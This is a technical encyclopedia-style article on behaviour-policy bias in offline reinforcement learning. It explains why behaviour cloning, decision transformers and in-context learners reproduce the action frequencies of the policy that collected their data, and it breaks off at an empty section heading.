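# Behaviour-policy bias in sequence models trained on offline data

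## Offline data, behaviour policies and sequence models that choose actions

Behaviour-policy bias is the tendency of models that learn to act from records of earlier decisions to favour the actions that appear most often in those records, whether or not they were good. The behaviour policy is the rule that a person or program used to choose those actions. The bias is studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward. It matters most for methods that emerged around 2021, when researchers began to train transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, on logs of behaviour much as they would on text.

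### A robot in a dark room

In an example task, a robot is in a room of 10 by 10 cells, one of which is an unmarked goal. At every step the robot can move one cell left, right, up or down, or stay put. It knows its own coordinates but nothing else about the room. A step that ends on the goal earns a reward of 1, and any other step earns 0. Each attempt lasts 100 steps, and then a new one begins.

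The cell where the robot stands is the state, and its move is the action. The 100-step attempt is an episode, the total reward collected over it is the return, and the step-by-step record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives every action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state $s$. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest expected return. (Strictly, the full state would include the goal's position, which the robot cannot observe, so each goal position is usually treated as a separate task.) Returns in this room vary widely between policies. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used random data from this room with an average return of 1.1, while a robot that went straight to the goal could spend most of the 100 steps there.

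One more quantity does a lot of work in this field. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following a stated policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the last step. Suppose the goal lies three cells to the robot's right and 20 steps remain. If the robot acts perfectly afterwards, moving right is worth 18, staying put is worth 17 and moving left is worth 16. One wrong move reduces the total reward only slightly when competent moves follow it. If the robot wanders at random afterwards, all three values fall close to zero. An action's value therefore always depends on the policy followed afterwards as well as on the action, which is easy to forget when all the data come from a bad policy.

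### Learning from a fixed record

A reinforcement learner ordinarily works by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing the reward and adjusting its policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that set much of the field's vocabulary, points out that this is expensive in robotics and education and dangerous in driving or medicine. Hospitals will not let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but they do hold treatment histories, in which the physicians' decisions can serve as the actions. Offline training uses a fixed set of trajectories like these, with no new interaction. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, in this case the physicians. In a log of customer-service conversations it would be the human operators, and in a robotics archive it would be the controllers the robot ran over the years.

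If a fixed dataset contains no visits to the rewarding part of the environment, a learner may have no way to discover it, whatever algorithm it uses. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this limit, then assume for the rest of their tutorial that the data cover high-reward behaviour well enough. That assumption is a strong one when the behaviour policy was poor, since a poor policy is likely to leave out good actions. A subtler difficulty is distributional shift. To improve on the behaviour in the data, a policy must at some point act differently, which takes it into situations where the data provide less information about what happens next.

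The simplest way to use a record is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state. With model parameters $\theta$ and dataset $D$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the recorded actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, practitioners usually replace the logarithm with the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. Neither version includes reward, so the loss is the same function whether the demonstrator is skilled or clumsy. Cloning a skilled demonstrator is sensible, but cloning a clumsy one gives a clumsy policy.

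Cloning has another weakness, which people sometimes confuse with behaviour-policy bias. Even a clone of a perfect demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, and a mistake can carry it into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to go on and makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues reproduce the classic result that if the clone errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in its training data, the best available bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. The bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$ if the correct labels covered the states that the clone itself visits. For a 100-step episode and a 1% error rate, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing, and the second is about one. Behaviour-policy bias instead concerns a model that accurately predicts the recorded actions when those actions are bad.

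### The decision transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of words, and predicts what comes next from what came before. To turn one into an agent, researchers write a trajectory out as a sequence and train the network to fill in the actions. The best-known design is the one that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed. It lays a trajectory out like this:

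$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1,\ \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2,\ \ldots,\ \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

The new element is $\hat{R}_t$, the return-to-go, or the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Suppose a robot reaches the goal on step three of a five-step episode, steps off it, then steps back on. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, so the returns-to-go are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because they wanted actions to depend on future rewards, and the raw rewards available when choosing an action are all from the past.

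Each return-to-go, state and action becomes one token. A small learned layer converts each kind of quantity into a vector (a convolutional network is used for images), and the model adds a vector that encodes the time step. The network's input is the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. In the Atari video-game experiments, $K$ was 30, except in Pong, where it was 50. A causal mask hides everything later in the sequence, so the prediction of $a_t$ can depend only on the current return-to-go, the current state and earlier tokens. Training minimises the cloning loss on the actions, averaged over the steps. Chen and colleagues also trained the network to predict states and returns, but found that this did not improve performance.

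Without the return-to-go tokens, the decision transformer is behaviour cloning that also conditions on earlier steps. Chen and colleagues built their cloning baseline for Atari by leaving these tokens out of the same network. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly places the decision transformer closer to conditional behaviour cloning than to methods that estimate action values. During training, the return-to-go is a label assigned to each step in hindsight, and the model learns which actions tended to occur with which labels.

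At test time the episode has not happened yet, so its true return-to-go is unknown and the user chooses a target return instead. For example, the goal might be in a fixed place and the user might choose a target of 90. The model receives 90 and the starting cell, and outputs an action, which the robot carries out. The program then subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new target and the new state to the input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the episode ends, without any change to the model's parameters. If the robot has collected a total reward of 20 after 30 steps, the return-to-go token is 70, with 70 steps left to earn it.

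Bista warns that a low target may produce mediocre behaviour, while a very high one may take the model outside anything in its data. The loop contains no search and no check that the target is achievable. People still build on the design, though. *Decision Titan* (2026), for example, adds a long-term memory that continues to train at test time.

### Adaptation inside the input

When the robot's goal moves to a new position, a model trained on many goal positions should explore, identify where the reward came from and do better on the next attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning would achieve this by updating the network's parameters. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the parameters fixed and adds the experience to the model's input.

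Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$ that depends on both the state and a context $c$, typically the agent's own history in the present task. In the dark room, the context is empty at first. By the second episode it contains the whole of the first, perhaps including the one moment when the robot received a reward of 1 at a particular cell. A model that uses its input well now heads for that cell. Moeini and colleagues call the rise in performance as context accumulates "in-context improvement", and they treat it as the defining feature of the method. They exclude the original decision transformer because it does not show this property. Its input usually covers less than one episode, which is too short to hold a record of improvement.

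A user can also skip the exploration and give the model a dataset from the new task at the start. Lee and colleagues test both approaches, using either expert or random trajectories for the second. Random trajectories are the more revealing test, because the model must act far better than the behaviour in the dataset.

How does a network acquire such an ability? The common answer, by the survey's account, is behaviour cloning again, now with a long input. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, train on the learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm, from its first fumbling episodes to its last. Lee and colleagues' decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict the best action for the task that the context comes from. The loss has the same form as before:

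$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, across episodes, and $a_t$ is the action the network must predict. Researchers often suppose that the trained network carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm as it processes its input. Moeini and colleagues present that as a hypothesis. What the loss demands is a good prediction of the target action given the history, and everything then turns on who chose the target actions.

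### The test grounds

Most of the evidence on behaviour-policy bias comes from a few small grid worlds and one collection of datasets.

The grid worlds come from Laskin and colleagues. Their Dark Room has 9 by 9 cells, and each episode starts at the centre and lasts 20 steps. A harder version has 17 by 17 cells and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the robot has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and receives a reward of 1 once for each. With 81 possible cells for each object, there are 6,561 tasks, and the model trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. Lee and colleagues used a 10 by 10 room with 100-step episodes and held out 20 goals for testing. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) still uses a room of that size.

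These grids suit the question well because the goal is invisible, so a robot that heads straight for it must have learned its location from the context. The experimenter also knows the best move in every cell and can produce data of whatever quality the experiment requires. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, though. A return of 15 is excellent in a 20-step room and poor in a 100-step one, and how the data was generated matters as much as the size of the room. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) reports different Dark Room results for the decision-pretrained transformer than Lee and colleagues did, and attributes the difference to its context data, which came from suboptimal policies instead of uniformly random ones.

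D4RL is a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released as a common benchmark for offline methods. Its most popular part has three simulated bodies, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. According to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aim is to run as fast as possible without falling, over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Each body comes with several datasets that differ in which policies chose the actions.

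| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Recorded steps in the 2020 release |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A policy with no training | 1 million |
| Medium | A policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early | 1 million |
| Medium-replay | Everything a learner did on its way to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts medium policy and expert | 2 million |

Fu and colleagues put results on a common scale, $100 \times (\text{score} - \text{random}) / (\text{expert} - \text{random})$, where 0 is the score from uniformly random actions and 100 is an expert's score.

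The word "medium" is looser than it looks. Chen and colleagues put the medium policy at about a third of the expert's score, and *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) at about half. Yet plain cloning of the medium data scored 43, 64 and 77 on the three bodies in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, and a clone seldom does much better than its source, so neither fraction is safe to rely on. The medium-replay data have a peculiarity that matters more. In the Hopper version that the 2023 paper describes, the average episode earns 467 and the best earns 3,193, not far below the expert average of 3,511. Most of that dataset is poor behaviour with a few good runs scattered through it. (It also has about twice as many steps as the 2020 release, a reminder that different papers may use different data under one name.)

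D4RL also contains tasks where the people or programs that produced the data were not trying to do what the test requires. In Maze2D a ball rolls through a maze, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot walks through one. The recordings may include a trip from A to B and another from B to C, while the test asks for A to C. Joining the two trips is called stitching. The Kitchen datasets record people controlling a robot arm to do household chores, and in the "mixed" version no single recording completes the whole test task. Fu and colleagues added such data because they thought recordings from partly trained policies alone gave a misleading picture of progress. They also concede that their benchmark does not explore environmental randomness in any depth. This gap especially affects return-conditioned models, because a high return in a random environment may be partly due to luck.

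Lin and colleagues describe imitation of weak trajectories as a biased learning signal. Suppose the record of the dark room comes from a robot that moved left far too often, so that "left" is the usual recorded action in most cells. A decision transformer trained on that record is placed in one of those cells with a target return of 90. An in-context learner is placed in the same cell, with an earlier episode in its input that shows the goal is to the right. Does the target return in the first case, or the earlier episode in the second, outweigh the bias towards "left" in the data?

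## Why next-action training reproduces the policy that collected the data

Suppose the record holds 1,000 visits to one cell of the dark room, and the goal is to the right of that cell. The robot that made the record moved left on 800 visits and chose each of the other four moves on 50. A model that copies these frequencies has an average cloning loss of 0.78 per visit. A model that moves right 80% of the time and makes each other move 5% of the time would be much better at the task, but its loss is 2.86. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model towards the robot's policy and away from the better one.

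### The minimum of the loss

This holds for any record. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. With unlimited data, the average loss in that state splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; -\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\log \beta(a \mid s) \;+\; \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\log\frac{\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

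The first part depends only on the behaviour policy, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi_\theta$ and $\beta$ agree on every action. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi_\theta$ matches the behaviour policy. In a finite record with a separate set of probabilities for each state, the loss is lowest when those probabilities match the recorded action frequencies. For this simple setting, *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the clone's probability of taking $a$ in $s$ as the number of times the demonstrator took $a$ in $s$ divided by the number of visits to $s$.

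Many datasets come from more than one person or program, and then $\beta$ is a mixture. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where each demonstrator is equally likely to have chosen the action in any situation. The average of their action distributions then minimises the loss. The expected reward of that average is the average of their expected rewards, so a model that samples its actions from it cannot beat the best demonstrator.

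More data brings the copy closer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the trajectories of the clone and those of the demonstrator. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is no more than

$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. Ten times as many trajectories cut the bound to a tenth. Foster and colleagues call the demonstrator an expert, as this literature usually does, but they stress that it can be any policy and need not be optimal. The result does require the demonstrator's policy to be among those the model can represent. This is where a larger model helps, although its larger $|\Pi|$ also loosens the bound a little.

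### Adding a target return

A return-conditioned model minimises the same loss with one more input, so its minimum is the behaviour policy's action distribution among trajectories that achieved the return $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what that distribution is. The probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then finishes with return $g$ is $\beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a)$. It is also $P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid s,g)$. Setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

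$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The first factor is the plain clone. The numerator is the probability of the return after this particular action, and it is the only place where the merits of the action come in. The denominator is the probability of the return from this state whatever the action, and since it is the same for all actions it only makes the probabilities add up to one. If it is zero, the behaviour policy never achieves that return from that state. The formula is then undefined, and whatever the network outputs is extrapolation. (For returns on a continuous scale, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.)

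Comparing two actions removes the denominator:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{right} \mid s,g)}{\pi(\text{left} \mid s,g)} \;=\; \frac{\beta(\text{right} \mid s)}{\beta(\text{left} \mid s)} \times \frac{P(g \mid s,\text{right})}{P(g \mid s,\text{left})}$$

In the cell above, the first ratio is 5 to 80, or 1 to 16. Conditioning on a target return therefore makes right more likely than left only if the behaviour policy reaches that return more than 16 times as often after a move to the right as after a move to the left. The probability of moving left falls to zero only if that move never leads to the target, even by luck.

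The behaviour policy also affects the second ratio, because $P(g \mid s,a)$, like an action value, depends on the policy followed after the action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment in which this reverses the ranking of two first moves. The better move leads to a state where the right action earns a reward of 1 each time, but the behaviour policy takes that action only 10% of the time. The worse move leads to a state where the right action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. A return of $k$ requires $k$ right actions after the better move, which has probability $0.1^k$, and $2k$ after the worse move, which has probability $0.25^k$. For a target return of 5, the worse move is therefore about 98 times as likely as the better one, even though the behaviour policy chooses evenly between them. The model learns which first move tended to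 precede a return of 5 in the data, whereas a competent player would want to know which one makes a high return possible.

The same structure appears when the input holds earlier episodes. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for a model whose context is a history $h$ from the present task:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g,h) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a,h)$$

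An episode that shows the goal is to the right can change the second factor a great deal, because it changes which moves are likely to lead to reward. In the setting Dai and colleagues study, it doesn't change the first factor. They say the resulting action distribution is biased towards the data-collection policy, and they propose dividing out the first factor during training.

### Two actions and one reward

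Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with one state and one decision, shown here with one particular choice of numbers. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and the reward is otherwise 0. The behaviour policy takes A only 10% of the time.

In 1,000 recorded attempts, the behaviour policy takes A about 100 times and B about 900 times, and each action gets a return of 1 in 90 attempts. Plain imitation takes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, for an average return of $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. A model conditioned on a return of 1 learns from the 180 attempts that got that return, half of which took A and half B. It therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing A would average 0.9. A is nine times as likely to return 1, but the behaviour policy takes B nine times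 as often, so the two ratios cancel exactly. The only other return in the record is 0, and conditioning on it makes the model even more likely to choose B.

One action succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the other in 90 of 900, so the counts are enough to tell which is better. But conditioning on success multiplies each success rate by how often the behaviour policy took that action.

Changing only how often the behaviour policy takes A gives these expected rewards:

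| Share of the record in which the action is A | Sampling from the plain clone | Conditioning on success | Always taking the clone's most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Conditioning beats the plain clone in every row, and a general result explains why. For rewards that mark only success or failure, the formula becomes $\beta(a \mid s)\,Q^\beta(s,a)/V^\beta(s)$, where $Q^\beta$ is the chance of success after the action and $V^\beta$ is the average chance of success in that state. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy. In a one-step problem, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rates across the behaviour policy's choices, divided by the square of their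 mean. For the 10% row this is $0.0576/0.0324$, or about 1.78, which matches the relative rise from 0.18 to 0.5.

So when conditioning on success fails, it does so by barely changing the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always taking the better action. The formula also implies that conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V^\beta(s)$, because no chance of success exceeds 1. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, an action it takes 1% of the time can rise to at most 2%.

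Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with $\beta$ as a whole, which can be a low standard when the dataset is pooled. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, study records in which the demonstrator pursued different tasks at different times. Training first averages the actions over all those tasks, then reweights them by how well they serve the requested task. The averaging can lower performance by more than the reweighting raises it. In their two-task example, the resulting policies earn about 13% less than the task-specific policies that produced the data. They point out that a more powerful network or a larger dataset cannot fix this, because the problem is in the distributions themselves, which the network is learning correctly.

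### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

The table's last column shows a workaround that needs no rewards. A model can take the most probable action every time instead of sampling from the distribution it learned, or it can come close to this by sampling at a low "temperature", a setting that concentrates probability on the most likely options. This works very well in the bottom two rows, but in the top two it does worse than ordinary sampling.

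Taking the most probable action corrects the demonstrator's mistakes when they are random. Suppose the robot in the dark room knows the right move but 60% of the time picks uniformly at random from the five moves. The right move then has probability $0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52$, and each of the others has 0.12. A clone that samples makes the wrong move 48% of the time, as the robot did, while a clone that takes the most probable move is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a demonstrator whose errors are spread evenly over all actions. They also trained transformers on chess games by players below a chosen rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated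 player resembles a noisy 1,500-rated player, but a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2,000-rated one. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A model's most probable answer can be right even when most of its training data is wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text by 100 simulated writers who each had only 20% of the facts right. The model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time, because the writers made errors independently and seldom gave the same wrong answer. As Abreu and colleagues note, real non-experts often share misconceptions, and then their most common answer is the misconception.

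The left-biased robot has a misconception of this kind. Its clone tries the right-hand cell one time in twenty when it samples its actions, but never at zero temperature. In the two-action example, taking the most probable action lowers the reward from 0.18 to 0.1. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for problems with a single state, the expected loss from copying the most frequent action shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows if the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time. Below one half the guarantee disappears, because some other action may be more frequent.

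When there are several states, a dataset can consist mostly of the best actions and still train a poor policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which the best actions can make up 91% of the data while the most frequent action is wrong in states that account for a tenth of the test. In this case, copying the most frequent action in each state loses at least 0.1 per decision on a scale from 0 to 1, however much data there is. The demonstrator's mistakes are harmless when the right action is the most common one in each state, and an average over the dataset reveals little about whether that is true.

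The bias does no harm if the behaviour policy is already optimal, and it is an advantage if the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues compare copying the most frequent action with choosing the action that has the highest average reward in the data. Even when the behaviour policy takes the best action at least 91% of the time, choosing by average reward can lose almost 0.3 on average, because an action with only a few recorded tries may look excellent by chance. Copying the most frequent action avoids this error. Removing the influence of $\beta$ therefore has a drawback, which is greatest when the demonstrator was good.

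### Other faults that look the same

A disappointing clone may suffer from something else entirely. Let $J$ be a policy's expected return and $\hat\pi$ the trained clone. Its shortfall from the best policy has two parts:

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \big[J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\beta)\big] + \big[J(\beta) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The second bracket measures failure to copy. Better imitation shrinks it but leaves the first bracket, which is 0.72 in the two-action example. In practice, it helps to compare the clone with the behaviour policy as well as with the best policy. If the clone matches the behaviour policy in both its choice of actions and its return, and that return is poor, the copying has succeeded and the poor return comes from the behaviour policy.

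**Missing actions.** In the two-action record, A appears 100 times, often enough to make its quality clear. If the behaviour policy had never taken A, reweighting the data could not recover it, because an action with zero probability stays at zero under any weight. An action can also be missing by chance. If the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time, the probability that it never appears in 100 visits is 0.37, and a clone built from counts then gives it zero probability. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that with too few demonstrations, the clone can lack the actions it needs to match the demonstrator, even after further training by trial and error. Their remedy spreads probability over more actions where data are scarce and roughly matches the ordinary clone where data are plentiful, so it restores missing actions but does not correct common bad ones.

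**Compounding errors** make a clone perform worse than its demonstrator, so they belong in the second bracket. They are also less inevitable than the classic quadratic bound suggests. Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is deterministic and the model can represent it, training with the log-likelihood loss gives a bound on the gap to the demonstrator that does not grow with episode length, provided that the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the model uses the same parameters at every step. In their experiments with Walker2d and an Atari game, the gap stayed flat or shrank as episodes lengthened. The usual remedy is interactive imitation, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes as adding expert supervision at the states the learned policy visits. If the left-biased robot were the supervisor, most of the extra labels would be "left".

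Some models cannot represent the demonstrator, for example when the demonstrator remembers earlier steps and the model sees only the current one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary next-step training can then produce a model whose error grows with sequence length, even though a model with a small error over the whole sequence was available. A similar fault arises when demonstrators solve a problem in different ways. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a model trained to minimise squared distance predicts the average and drives straight into it. A network with a richer output can represent both routes, and it will use each about as often as the demonstrators did. For example, when trained on the record from the dark room, it moves left 80% of the time.

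## When asking for a high return improves on the data, and when it does not

In the two-action example, asking for a return of 1 only partly removed the behaviour-policy bias, because the worse action sometimes returned 1 too. A target return removes the bias completely when bad actions never lead to the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues formalise this as a theorem.

### Three conditions for reaching the target

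The theorem concerns a return-conditioned model with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit it exactly. Each episode has $H$ steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and $f(s)$ is the target return-to-go in state $s$. There are three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
- Near-determinism: each action in each state has one normal outcome, and the actual reward or next state differs from it with probability at most $\epsilon$.
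- A consistent target: after each step, the new target is the old one minus the reward just received.

The model's average return $J(\pi_f)$ then falls short of the average target by a limited amount:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If nothing in the environment is random, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model reaches its target. If the target is also the best return possible from each starting state, the model acts optimally, however poor the behaviour policy was.

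The proof shows what happens to the behaviour policy's habits. Under Bayes' rule, the model multiplies $\beta(a \mid s)$ by the probability of the target after the action and divides by its probability before the action. In a deterministic environment an action leads to one known reward and one known next state. The probability of the target after the action therefore equals the probability of the reduced target in the next state, which is what the model divides by one step later. Over a whole episode these terms cancel in pairs, and the probability of a sequence of actions becomes

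$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_H \mid s_1) \;=\; \frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_\beta(g \mid s_1)} \quad \text{if the sequence earns } g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

So the model samples only sequences that earn the target return, in proportion to how often the behaviour policy produces them. The behaviour policy still affects which of these sequences the model follows, but it no longer affects the return.

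Suppose the left-biased robot has 20 steps remaining and the goal is fixed three cells to its right, so it can earn at most 18. Any first move other than right puts 18 out of reach. A model trained on unlimited data from this robot and asked for a return of 18 would therefore always start by moving right, although the robot seldom did.

The decision transformer meets the third condition automatically, because the program that runs it subtracts each reward from the target. Without that subtraction, the robot would still have a target of 18 after collecting 10, with only eight steps left. That target would be impossible to reach, and the cancellation in the proof would fail.

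The other two conditions are harder to meet. With 100 steps and a return coverage of 0.1, the bound is $120{,}000\,\epsilon$. No return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about one step in 1,200 has an unexpected outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give examples that match the bound up to a constant factor, so a sharper proof could not remove the dependence on $\epsilon/\alpha$.

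### High returns that come from luck

In one of these examples, a safe action always pays 0.9, while a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time and averages 0.5. Only the gamble can pay 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average.

This fault is different from behaviour-policy bias. If the behaviour policy took the safe action 99% of the time, a plain clone would average 0.892, but a model asked for a return of 1 would still gamble every time, because the target overrides the good behaviour it would otherwise copy. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know not to request the best return in the data. In the earlier two-action example, no choice of target helps.

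Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small game with three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The first gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5, and the second gamble has an even lower average. The behaviour policy picks among the three at random. Of the episodes that return 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the first gamble, so a model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages about −0.17. More data does not fix this, because the model only learns these proportions more exactly. After training on 100,000 recorded steps, a decision transformer averaged −0.02 with the target return that worked best. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns action values and lowers them for actions with little support in the data, always found the safe action.

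Selecting for a return also selects for the random events that helped produce it, which the model cannot reproduce. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way reliably achieves a goal only when the goal carries no information about the environment's chance outcomes beyond what the earlier states and actions provide. A return of 1 from a gamble does not meet this condition, because it reveals that the gamble was won.

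Their repair, ESPER, groups similar trajectories into clusters, replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average, and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on those averages. One network assigns the clusters, and a second tries to predict each next state partly from the cluster label. Training pushes the first network towards labels that help to predict the actions but not the environment's random outcomes. In the gambling game, winning and losing gambles share a cluster with an average return of −2.5. A request for a return of 1 then matches only the safe action, and ESPER earned that return.

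Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on a version of the puzzle game 2048 in which making a 128 tile earns a reward of 1. ESPER scored 0.81, against 0.70 for CQL and 0.57 for the decision transformer. Increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not improve the return-conditioned model. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99, but the size of its lead is unclear because the paper reports the decision transformer's score as 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results vary with the clusters it finds.

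Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER does not handle random rewards and can blend two very different behaviours whose average returns match. Their method learns a code that summarises the rest of a trajectory. Training penalises the code for carrying any information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the action already provide. At test time, the program draws many codes, estimates the average return that follows from each, and gives the model the one with the highest estimate, so the user never chooses a target. If the code carries no such extra information and there are no fitting errors, the estimate equals the average return the model actually gets.

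Yang and colleagues tried this on the two-action problem in which the behaviour policy rarely takes the better action. With 1,000 recorded attempts, their method came close to the best possible reward at every frequency of the better action they tested, from 10% to 50%. The return-conditioned model split its choices evenly between the two actions at all of these frequencies. For a single decision, conditioning on an expected outcome can therefore remove the behaviour-policy bias as well as the effect of luck, because each code can stand for one action regardless of how common that action was in the data.

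Yang and colleagues also used FrozenLake, a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, and made the data worse by mixing in random actions. With 30% random actions, their method and the decision transformer performed about equally well. With 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, while their method still produced reasonable policies. In longer tasks, however, the expected return attached to a code depends on what the behaviour policy did later in the episode, and they acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching.

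Russo proposes a simpler correction, which scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, marks each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its return, and then conditions on success. In the example with the safe return of 0.9, the safe action is marked a success 90% of the time and the gamble 10%. If the behaviour policy chooses evenly between them, the new policy takes the safe action 90% of the time and averages 0.82. The guarantee that conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy still holds. But the correction does not remove the behaviour-policy bias. In the two-action problem, the returns are already 0 or 1, so the marking changes nothing and the average stays at 0.5.

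A common alternative is to count every return above some threshold as a success. Russo studies this with 100 actions, of which 99 have volatile rewards that average 0.5 and one has steady rewards that average 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, the steady action succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so conditioning on success makes the steady action more likely to be chosen. At 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so conditioning makes it less likely. Raising the threshold can therefore improve the policy a great deal, until most of the trajectories that pass it do so by luck.

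### Good returns that are too rare

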